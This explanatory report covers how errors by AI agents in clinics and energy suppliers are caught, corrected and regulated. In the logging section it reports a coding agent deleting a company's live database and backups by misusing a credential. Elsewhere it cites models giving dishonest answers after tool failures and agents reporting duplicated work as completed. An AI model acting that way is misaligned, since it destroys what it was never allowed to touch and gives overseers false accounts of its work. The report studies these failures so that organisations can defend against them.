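Physicians rated only one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, and two investigators later decided that it posed no risk. The omissions mostly involved plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that deserved more emphasis. The study reports that physicians could identify these gaps and that none changed an immediate decision.

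These results are encouraging, but 100 summaries are only 8% of the total, and the true omission rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 35%. More importantly, the 25% figure includes only omissions that a physician noticed.

Reviewers can catch invented facts more easily than omissions, because an invented fact appears in the draft, where they can check it. If the draft of Ms A's summary says that she is allergic to penicillin, the physician can follow the citation and find no allergy recorded there. If the draft leaves out that a doctor stopped her warfarin, there is no sentence to question and no citation to follow. The physician has to remember the change or reread the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Citations don't reveal omissions, so a summary can be dangerous even when every sentence has a correct source.

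A physician who looked after Ms A all week may well remember the warfarin, but a nurse who has never met her and reads the summary a day later would be much less likely to notice the omission.

The pilot also shows that reviewers can misjudge their own work. More than 65% of the physicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which wasn't statistically significant. Average exhaustion scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20, though two of the ten physicians who answered the survey had higher burnout scores than before.

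### How much is there to review?

Sentinel rated 33.2% of home readings as urgent or emergencies, while the fixed thresholds flagged 55.8%. For every 1,000 readings, that means 332 same-day reviews with Sentinel and 558 with the thresholds. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 55 hours with Sentinel and 93 with the thresholds, a difference of about five nurses' shifts.

Too many alerts also make each review worse. Kim and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode 38% to 60% of alerts from home monitoring and decision-support software. Some of those alerts were surely useless, but a nurse who dismisses half of her alerts can easily dismiss some that matter.

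Reviewing only flagged cases can't reveal undertriage, however carefully the nurses work. In the invented clinic from earlier, nurses who review all 135 flagged messages will learn that about 30% of the flags are correct, but not that another ten urgent patients are among the 865 unflagged messages. They would see the same 135 messages even if there were 100 such patients.

The clinic can find out by having clinicians review a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose they check n cases and find no misses. If the true share of misses among unflagged cases is m, the chance of that result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m that is still reasonably compatible with it, at 95% confidence, comes from

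(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, m is about 1%. If the clinicians found one miss, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

Sentinel would almost certainly fail such an audit. Of the 323 readings that it did not flag and on which most clinicians agreed, 12 (3.7%) needed action. An audit of 300 similar readings would find about 11 misses on average, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 80,000.

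A 1% limit can also sound safer than it is. In the invented clinic, 1% of the 865 unflagged messages is nearly nine patients a week. The agent correctly flagged 40, so it could miss almost one in five urgent patients and still pass the audit.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every miss. When Kim and colleagues compared individual clinicians with their peers, the clinicians caught only about 70% of the readings that needed action. If auditors do no better, the 1% limit becomes about 1.4%. The clinic should therefore have more than one person check each case, without showing them the agent's rating.

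A random sample may also include very few patients like Ms A. If a tenth of unflagged cases come from people who have just left hospital, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. Finding no miss in 30 cases shows only that the miss rate for that group is probably below 10%. To learn more about these patients, the clinic has to audit more of them.

### Review in name only

An organisation can have a person sign every decision without anyone examining it. This is the central issue in two disputes over American health insurers, though neither insurer's software is an agent of the kind described here.

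Cigna used software called PxDx to compare a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures it accepts for that diagnosis. The software flagged mismatches, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company documents, that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That isn't enough time to open a patient's file. Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool for speeding up payment of routine claims, and points out that the reviews took place after treatment.

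nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families have sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care against the advice of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides staff and doesn't make coverage decisions.

The lawsuit also alleges a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Even if that share is right, it doesn't give the error rate for all denials. By the families' own account, very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases. The figure has the same weakness as reviewing only flagged cases, because nobody has checked a random sample of the rest.

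Courts have so far settled little of this. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. The following month, a federal judge in California let part of a case against Cigna continue. Both rulings were about whether the lawsuits could proceed, so neither established that the allegations were true. The cases may have progressed since then.

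An organisation can check for this problem in its own logs. If a supervisor at Mr B's supplier approves 400 disconnection letters in an hour, she has nine seconds for each, too little time to check the register of medical needs. An approval rate close to 100% is more ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent is very good or that nobody is reading its recommendations.

### Designs that help reviewers

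The simplest change is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer. Ms A's nurse would read the message and choose a level of urgency before seeing the agent's rating. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. However, physicians in the trial that compared first and second opinions improved with both, so the order may matter less for overall accuracy than for catching errors. Deciding first also takes longer, so a clinic might reserve it for decisions that could do serious harm.

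Another approach is to make the answer easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably solve this. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For Ms A, that favours showing the nurse the two weights with their dates rather than a paragraph of reasoning about fluid retention. Because citations can be very persuasive, the screen should also show how old each source is and whether any other source contradicts it.

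There is some direct evidence that warnings on individual cases help reviewers. In a randomized trial, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with or without a warning system. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. The system showed ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The result is promising, but language models miss many of the same errors, and the light could be green for those.

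Omissions need a different remedy. A summary could have fixed headings for information it must include, such as stopped medicines, pending tests and doubts about the diagnosis. If the agent finds nothing to put under a heading, the space stays empty and the physician knows where to look. The gaps in the Stanford summaries make this idea plausible, though the pilot didn't test it.

Organisations can also test their reviewers as these trials did. The supplier could add a few letters with known errors to its supervisor's queue, block them from being sent, and count how many she rejects. If she approves a disconnection letter to a customer whose file lists an oxygen concentrator, the supplier learns that her approval wouldn't protect Mr B. Before blaming her, it should check whether she had the medical register on her screen and enough time to read it.

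## What should happen when the agent has made an error?

Some errors will get past both the automatic checks and the reviewers. What happens next depends on whether the software can detect the error. If the pharmacy system doesn't answer a request about Ms A, the agent gets a timeout and can react. If the agent books her call for another patient with the same surname, every system reports success, so nobody has a reason to look for a mistake.

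In other failures, a tool call appears to succeed but returns incomplete data. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as the full set. If a tool cut off Ms A's medicine list before the entry for warfarin, the agent would miss the drug's interaction with ibuprofen.

### Ms A's empty allergy list

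Suppose a doctor wants to give Ms A penicillin and the agent looks up her allergies.

| What the agent gets back | What it means | Can the agent conclude that she has no allergy? |
|---|---|---|
| An entry reading "no known allergies" | Someone checked and found none | Yes, if the entry is recent |
| An empty list marked "not asked" | Nobody knows | No |
| An empty list with no reason | Nobody knows | No |
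| An error | The lookup failed | No |
| An empty result, because the agent searched for "penicillin" and the system uses another term | The system didn't understand the question | No |

FHIR, the standard for exchanging health data, can express most of these differences. SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?* explains that an empty list can carry a code for why it is empty. In an example from HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide*, "no known allergies" is a separate record that the agent can retrieve. If the agent finds no such entry, it should ask.

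The failure in the last row is the hardest to detect. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in commercial data services. One search for people with the job level "vp" returned 28,417 results, while the same search for "vice_president" returned none, without an error. Language models detected such failures in 12% of cases, and in 41% they wrongly told the user that nothing existed. When the tool's schema listed the accepted terms, the models stopped using wrong ones. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used, but this remedy doesn't depend on that platform.

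When a tool fails, returning an explicit error is much safer than returning a blank. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly old model, 688 requests for facts that its tool then failed to supply. With an ordinary business prompt, the model never answered dishonestly when the tool returned an error. When the tool reported success but returned nothing, 8.1% of answers were dishonest, and when it returned a redacted value, 45.3% were. Making the model first write a line stating whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every tool result was unusable, so the study can't show how often that line would make the model reject good data.

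### Retrying without acting twice

When the software can see a failure, the right response depends on what failed.

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The system is busy | Wait, then retry |
| The request has the wrong format | Correct it, then retry |
| A check or a permission blocks the request | Don't retry; pass the case to a person |
| A read times out | Retry |
| A write times out | Find out whether it took effect, or retry in a way that can't repeat it |

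Retries need a limit on their number and total time. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, three attempts will all fail only once in 1,000 times. During an outage, however, every attempt fails, and retrying only delays a person finding out.

A timeout on a write is the hardest case. Suppose the agent sends the billing system a request to create a payment plan for Mr B and gets no response. If the request was lost, the agent should send it again. If only the response was lost, a second request could create a second plan and take two payments a month from his account.

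The agent can check whether the plan exists before it retries, but the first request may still be on its way. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Until a delayed request arrives, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. If an agent waits five minutes and then retries, it will complete the task if the first request was lost, but create a duplicate if that request arrives after ten minutes.

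Li tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. The six strongest did very well when a check could settle the matter, and badly when it couldn't:

| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the answer was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

A request identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key, can prevent duplicates. The agent's software attaches the identifier to the request and reuses it for every retry. If the billing system has already carried out a request with that identifier, it returns the first result without repeating the action. In a comparison with four models, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs when every write accepted an identifier. Among 432 retries that reused the original identifier while the first request was still on its way, none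 produced a duplicate.

The identifier has to stay the same across retries. The method in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time window. If the model rewords Mr B's plan before retrying, or the retry falls in the next window, the identifier changes and no longer prevents a duplicate. It is safer to create the identifier once, when the agent first proposes the plan, and store it. The receiving system must also keep it long enough to recognise a late retry. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keeps it for 24 hours by default, so a retry two days later could create a second plan.

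Automatic retries without identifiers do more harm than good. When software resent failed requests without involving the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Agents created fewer duplicates when they could not check whether a write had worked, because they usually asked a person instead. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so its final report is a poor way to find these errors.

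### A plan without a hold

Some tasks fail halfway. Suppose Mr B agrees to a payment plan by phone at 2 pm, and his supplier is due to disconnect him at 9 am the next day. The agent must create the plan in the billing system and place a hold in the disconnection system.

| Time | What happens | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The billing system creates the plan | Save the plan's number |
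| 14:01 | The request for a hold times out | Retry with the same identifier |
| 14:03 | The retry times out | Look for a hold in the disconnection system; it shows none |
| 14:05 | The third attempt times out | Stop and alert someone who can cancel the disconnection by hand |
| 14:06 | Mr B is still on the phone | Tell him that the plan exists but the hold isn't confirmed |
| 09:00 | The disconnection is due | Block it until someone has resolved the request for a hold |

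The software should keep Mr B's plan and keep trying to place the hold. A common way to deal with a half-finished task is to undo the part that worked, which here would mean cancelling the plan. The two systems' records would then match again, but Mr B would have neither a plan nor a hold.

Placing the hold first would be better still. If the plan then failed, Mr B would keep his electricity while somebody fixed the problem, and the supplier would lose a little time. The hold is also easier to retry, because placing it twice has the same effect as placing it once.

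When an action can't be undone, the organisation needs a compensating step, a new action that makes up for the first. If the agent charges Mr B twice, the supplier can refund him. But Li is right to count a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the second charge could leave Mr B without money for food until the refund arrives. If the supplier has cut him off, it can reconnect him, but he needs a supply of oxygen until it does. A compensating step can fail like any other write, so it needs its own identifier, a limit on retries and a person to take over.

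### Safe defaults

Once the retries run out, the software needs a default that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. In triage, doing nothing is dangerous because Ms A's message might go unread. Nobody knows yet how urgent her case is, so it should go to a person within the time limit for the most urgent class. For Sentinel, the home-monitoring agent, that limit would be an hour. The clock should start when her message arrives, and separate software should track it, because a crashed agent can't report the failure.

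A business should by default stop adverse actions, such as disconnections, late fees and referrals to debt collectors. Protective actions should continue, because a rule that stopped everything would also stop the hold on Mr B's disconnection.

These defaults take little staff time when a single run fails, but they can take a great deal when many runs fail at once. Suppose an outage leaves a clinic with 300 unrated readings. At ten minutes each, full reviews would take 50 hours of nurses' time, so the clinic would need 50 nurses to finish within an hour.

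The clinic needs a fallback that doesn't use the language model. In Sentinel's test, fixed limits on weight, blood pressure and oxygen flagged every emergency, but they flagged more than half of all readings. They would cut the 300 readings to about 167. The slowest clinician in that test took a median of 28 seconds per reading. At that speed, two nurses could look at all 167 within the hour and then review the worst cases fully. This would be less safe than normal service, because clinicians working at about that speed missed around 30% of the readings that needed action. The clinic should also practise the fallback, because nurses who have relied on an agent for a year may have lost the habit of sorting the readings themselves.

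Delaying 2,000 disconnection warnings by a day does the supplier little harm. A pause of several weeks does more harm, both to the supplier and to customers, because customers' debts keep growing. The supplier therefore needs staff who can decide the most urgent cases by hand.

### Finding the errors nobody saw

A wrong but valid action produces no alert, so the organisation has to look for it. It can audit actions at random or follow up outcomes, for example by checking which patients in the routine queue were admitted to hospital within a week. A clinician has to read these cases because some of the admissions were unavoidable, but reviewing them is a much better way to find errors than reviewing the whole queue.

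Drift monitoring tracks whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the invented clinic from earlier, the agent flags 13.5% of 1,000 messages a week. Chance alone would typically move that figure by about one percentage point, so a fall to 9% would need an explanation. The clinic should also track how often lookups return nothing, because a sudden rise could mean that someone has renamed the medicine codes. But an error present since the first day causes no drift, and a change that affects only patients like Ms A may be too small to notice in the total.

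Complaints can reveal errors that no measurement covers. NHS North East London's *Action Required* (2025) describes a case that didn't involve AI, in which a small number of people told NHS England that they were due for screening but had not received an invitation. Their complaints didn't show how widespread the problem was, but a search of the records then found 5,261 people who might have missed an invitation because of incomplete registrations with a doctor.

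People can complain only about errors they notice. Digital Health's *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* describes patients whose records wrongly showed that they had received a vaccine, so they wouldn't get another invitation, which might have revealed the error. Mr B is in the same position if his payment plan goes to his old address.

### Searching records for harm

Software can also search medical records for signs of past errors. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SAFE-AI, a system they built and tested on 300 ambulance records of children whose hearts had stopped. SAFE-AI looks for mistakes with epinephrine (adrenaline), such as a dose at least ten times too high or a delay of ten minutes or more.

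Despite the title, SAFE-AI isn't an agent in the sense used here, because the model doesn't choose what to do next. Experts first wrote down the facts that each type of error depends on and linked them in a graph. To look for an overdose, the software works backwards through the graph and finds that it needs the child's weight and the dose. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, extracts these from the record, and fixed code uses them to check for an overdose. For a child of 20 kg, the recommended dose is 0.2 mg, so the code reports a severe overdose at 2 mg or more. The same model drafted that code during development, and experts checked it before use.

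Two clinicians reviewed each record independently and settled their disagreements by consensus. The table compares SAFE-AI with the same model making the whole judgement itself.

| | Overdose: model alone | Overdose: SAFE-AI | Delay: model alone | Delay: SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| Errors found (sensitivity) | 90% | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Flags that were correct | 72% | 85% | 66% | 69% |

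SAFE-AI raised fewer false alarms about overdoses than the plain model but missed more overdoses. The plain model might be the better choice for a search whose results a person will check anyway.

The paper reports these results inconsistently. The accuracies in its abstract, 97.9% for overdoses and 91.6% for delays, don't match its detailed results. Its statistical comparison also implies that SAFE-AI got every overdose case right that the plain model did, yet the plain model found more overdoses. The tool's accuracy is hard to know until Trujillo and colleagues resolve these discrepancies.

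The detailed figures also imply that about 43% of the records contained an overdose. If only 5% did, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 28% of SAFE-AI's overdose flags would be correct. The tool could still be useful, because it takes under a minute per record and a clinician takes more than ten.

The most common fault in SAFE-AI itself was failing to extract a fact, which affected 22 records. Trujillo and colleagues list these failures as missed errors, and some involved empty values. So SAFE-AI, a tool for finding safety problems, seems to have sometimes treated missing information as a sign that nothing was wrong.

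A graph makes some searches much simpler. For example, the supplier can query it for every customer with medical equipment who has received a disconnection warning since the agent started work. This query would find customers the agent overlooked, but not those whose equipment nobody recorded.

### What a log must hold

In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment and misused a credential with full access. Leib (2026)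 reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours.

This agent wasn't making decisions about patients or customers, but investigators would need the same kinds of records to reconstruct an error about Mr B.

| The log should hold | Question about PocketOS | Question about Mr B |
|---|---|---|
| The task, the instructions and the version of the model | Did anyone ask for a deletion? | Which payment policy applied? |
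| The data the agent read, with sources and times | Did anything identify the database as live? | Did the register show his oxygen concentrator? |
| Each exact request, with its identifier and credential | What made the deletion possible? | Did a retry create a second plan? |
| Each response from the receiving system | What did Railway delete? | Did the hold take effect? |
| Each check and approval, with what the reviewer saw | Could anything have stopped it? | Did the supervisor see the medical facts? |

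The log must keep the data as they were when the agent acted. If it contains only "checked medicine list" and someone has since corrected the list, nobody can tell whether the agent overlooked Ms A's warfarin or the warfarin was missing from the list. Keeping these data makes the log a second copy of sensitive records, so the clinic has to restrict access to it.

The agent should not be able to change or delete the log. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, and a log stored in the same place could have been lost too. Crane also says the agent confessed in writing, but a model generates such an explanation after the event, and it may not match what caused the deletion.

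Railway later recovered the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). A delay like this can give somebody time to cancel an otherwise irreversible action.

### Putting it right for the person

The person affected needs to know about the error soon enough to act on it. If the agent told Ms A that she could take ibuprofen when she shouldn't, a nurse should phone her before anyone corrects the record. The nurse should tell her what was wrong, ask whether she has taken any, and explain what to do now.

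Correcting the record can be difficult. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London patient who was invited to diabetic screening although he didn't have diabetes. Annie, a tool that summarises documents and may not be an agent, had written a summary in his record that falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. According to Patient Safety Learning, he at first took the letter for an administrative error. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the next day. After requesting his full records, he was able to trace it to Annie because the entry was labelled as AI-generated.

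A clinic should mark a false diagnosis as withdrawn, with the date and the reason, and stop the agent from using it. If the clinic deletes the entry instead, nobody will be able to make sense of decisions based on it. The clinic can also use the log to find which other runs retrieved the diagnosis, and so which other decisions need review.

Suppose the supplier sent Mr B's payment plan to his old address, took his silence as a refusal, added a late fee and referred him to a debt collector. Correcting his address does not reverse the fee or the referral. Someone with the power to cancel the fee and recall the debt should reconsider both decisions, even if he has no legal right to contest them. That person should start from the corrected facts, not the agent's conclusion, and offer him the plan again on its original terms.

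The debt collector has its own copy of the error and may have passed it on to a credit agency. The supplier should tell everyone it sent the wrong information to and get confirmation that each has corrected it. It should also check Mr B's record again a few weeks later, because an automatic update from one of those copies could put the error back.

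## What does the law require when such an agent affects a person?

If an agent makes a mistake, the rights Ms A and Mr B have depend mostly on where they live and what the agent is for. In the European Union, the AI Act covers many uses of AI, and data protection law adds rights over automated decisions. The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, so Ms A would rely on rules for medical software and health insurers there, and Mr B would rely on rules for credit.

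### Which agents are high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on two kinds of "high-risk" system. The first is systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. The second is, broadly, systems that fall under a product law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, where the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply Annex III to concrete cases. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, say that the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators.

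| What the software does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency department patients without assessing them clinically | Yes |
| Ranks people for a local authority's home care | Yes |
| Flags benefit claims as suspicious, for a person to investigate | Yes |
| Summarises medical reports for a benefits officer, who must review the relevant information | Usually not |
| Scores people's credit to decide who gets electricity | Yes |
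| Tailors marketing, with no part in judging anyone's credit | No |
| Sets the price of health insurance | Yes |
| Checks whether a health insurance claim is valid | Not under the insurance rule |

Ms A's agent is hard to classify. It sorts messages from people at home, so it may not count as emergency triage. But it judges whether her heart failure is getting worse, so it is probably a medical device and could be high-risk under Annex I. If it isn't a device and the clinic works for a public authority, the home-care example suggests it could still be high-risk, because its ranking affects who gets a public health service first.

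The draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or credit, and it counts electricity as an essential service. The next-best-action formula uses a very similar measure, the 0.15 chance that Mr B clears his debt on a payment plan. If the supplier's agent used that estimate to decide whether he keeps his electricity, the agent would look high-risk. If the agent only chose between sending a reminder and offering a plan, the supplier could argue that the agent was tailoring messages. Mr B could not easily find out which of these the agent was doing.

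The European Commission explains that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and that human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that classification. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Human involvement affects the classification only as evidence for an exemption, for example that the system does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

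The European Commission seems too lenient about summaries. Its examples of exempt systems include one that summarises medical reports, on the grounds that the officer must review the relevant information before deciding. But reviewers can easily miss what a summary leaves out.

A developer also can't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into parts. If one component retrieves Mr B's payments, a second estimates whether he will pay and a third sends the letter, the draft treats all three as a single system. It explicitly applies this to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

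### Oversight, explanation and the new dates

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it properly. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. For the uses in Annex III, the organisation must also tell people that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

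Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. A regulator might well decide that nine seconds per disconnection letter isn't oversight, but it would have to argue that from general words like "effectively". Six months is also a rather short time to keep a log, because Mr B might discover the damage to his credit record a year later, when he applies for a loan.

Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the system is listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mr B could use this right if his supplier's agent counts as a credit-scoring system, but Ms A might not be able to if her agent is high-risk only as a medical device.

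Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Classification and Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
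| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

It is unclear whether the right to an explanation, in the last row, can be used yet. The right has formally existed since August, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But it applies to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027. If Mr B asked for an explanation today, his supplier could plausibly reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

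Medical devices may also face lighter requirements than other high-risk systems. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it can then limit the Act's overlapping requirements. These could include Article 14, so the oversight rules for Ms A's agent may come partly from device law.

### When does a score count as the decision?

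Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

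Disconnecting Mr B would clearly be significant enough. The supplier could argue that the decision wasn't solely automated because a supervisor approved the letter. The Court of Justice of the EU weakened that defence in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person might not get an explanation from either company, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't count as having decided anything.

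The same reasoning should apply to an agent's rating. If Ms A's nurse almost always accepts the agent's level of urgency, the rating is probably the decision in practice. The case involved two separate companies, so a clinic that runs its own agent could argue that its situation is different. But European data protection regulators had already advised that a person's involvement must be meaningful and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. An organisation's logs of approval rates and review times could therefore become evidence against it.

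Even where one of the exceptions applies, a decision of this kind can't be based on health data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This protects Ms A from careless automation but makes it harder to protect Mr B, because the supplier needs to know about his oxygen concentrator and may need his consent before software can use that fact to decide automatically.

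### What must the explanation contain?

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated their credit too low. The EU Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. It may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

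A knowledge-graph agent can produce a full list of its queries and results, but that list alone would not satisfy this ruling. Mr B needs an explanation closer to "we sent the warning because our records showed no medical equipment".

The supplier also has to check that such an explanation is true. This takes more work for an agent than for a fixed formula, because an agent can give different answers to the same case. Suppose the supplier reruns Mr B's case 20 times with the original record, and the agent sends the warning 18 times. The supplier then adds the oxygen concentrator to the record and repeats the test, and the agent sends the warning once. The supplier now has good grounds to tell him that the missing entry made the difference. But it can run this test only if it has kept the original data and still has access to the same model.

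### Has Article 22 changed?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments seem to have had doubts too, as their first compromise text appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

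Lawmakers handled the AI Act amendments separately because the August deadlines were close, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Those amendments became law in July and did not change the GDPR. The GDPR proposal was still under negotiation in late May, when the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out another revised text. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore appears to be unchanged, though Mr B's rights could still change before the AI Act's main duties apply to his supplier.

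### American rules for medical software

In the United States, Ms A's protection depends first on whether the agent is a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software has to meet four criteria. Here is how two functions of Ms A's agent might do:

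| Criterion | Warning to the nurse about warfarin and ibuprofen | Rating that Ms A needs a call today |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images or certain device signals | Met | Unclear, because it uses a series of home readings |
| It works with medical information | Met | Probably met |
| It supports a health professional's decision | Typically met | Doubtful if it predicts an imminent emergency |
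| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Met if the sources are on the screen | Doubtful if the decision is time-critical |

The first function is fairly safe. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, lists drug-interaction alerts among the examples that typically meet the third criterion.

The urgency rating is more likely to count as a device. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates someone's future cardiovascular risk from established data can be exempt, but software that predicts imminent events can't. The FDA's reasoning about time is sensible, because a nurse who must act within minutes can't check the basis of a recommendation, even if the software displays it.

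Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA's January guidance moved time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the agency's overall approach. The National Law Review found at least one passage that still puts it under the third, possibly by oversight. The rating would fail under either criterion.

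"Time-critical" is not defined. Sentinel's one-hour deadline probably counts and its 14-day deadline probably doesn't, but Ms A's same-day call is somewhere in between.

The new guidance is more lenient toward software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is "clinically appropriate", though the agency doesn't define that term either. A warning against ibuprofen for Ms A might qualify. This exception doesn't cover software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event.

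The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. If the agent writes directly to Ms A about her painkillers, that function falls outside the exemption. Placing an order most likely does too, because the agent would be acting rather than recommending.

Under the EU's AI Act, a nurse's review doesn't change the agent's class, but in the United States, her ability to check the agent's reasons helps decide whether the FDA regulates it as a device. This gives developers a good reason to show the agent's sources. A graph agent does this well, though sources can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

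### Insurers and credit

American law is more specific than the AI Act about an insurer using an agent to decide how long it will pay for Ms A's care after hospital. At 74 she is old enough for Medicare, the public insurance programme, and may have chosen a private Medicare Advantage plan. These plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Before a plan denies care as unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. In 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that an algorithm may assist them, but that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's care. Families accuse UnitedHealth of using predictions from nH Predict in much this way.

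California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to state-regulated insurers. AI can't deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the patient's own history and the treating provider's recommendation. An AI tool can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the law. The law probably wouldn't help Ms A if she were in a Medicare Advantage plan, since federal rules largely displace state ones there.

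By contrast, the European Commission's draft under the AI Act leaves the handling of health insurance claims outside the high-risk insurance category, though it acknowledges that the outcome may affect how people benefit from their insurance. This exclusion is strange because a wrongly refused claim could leave Ms A without care, whereas an overpriced policy costs her money.

Mr B's position is worse. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a company that refuses someone credit generally has to notify them within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. "Your score was too low" isn't a sufficient reason. The company must meet this requirement however complicated its model is, so it can't comply if it can't work out why its agent refused someone.

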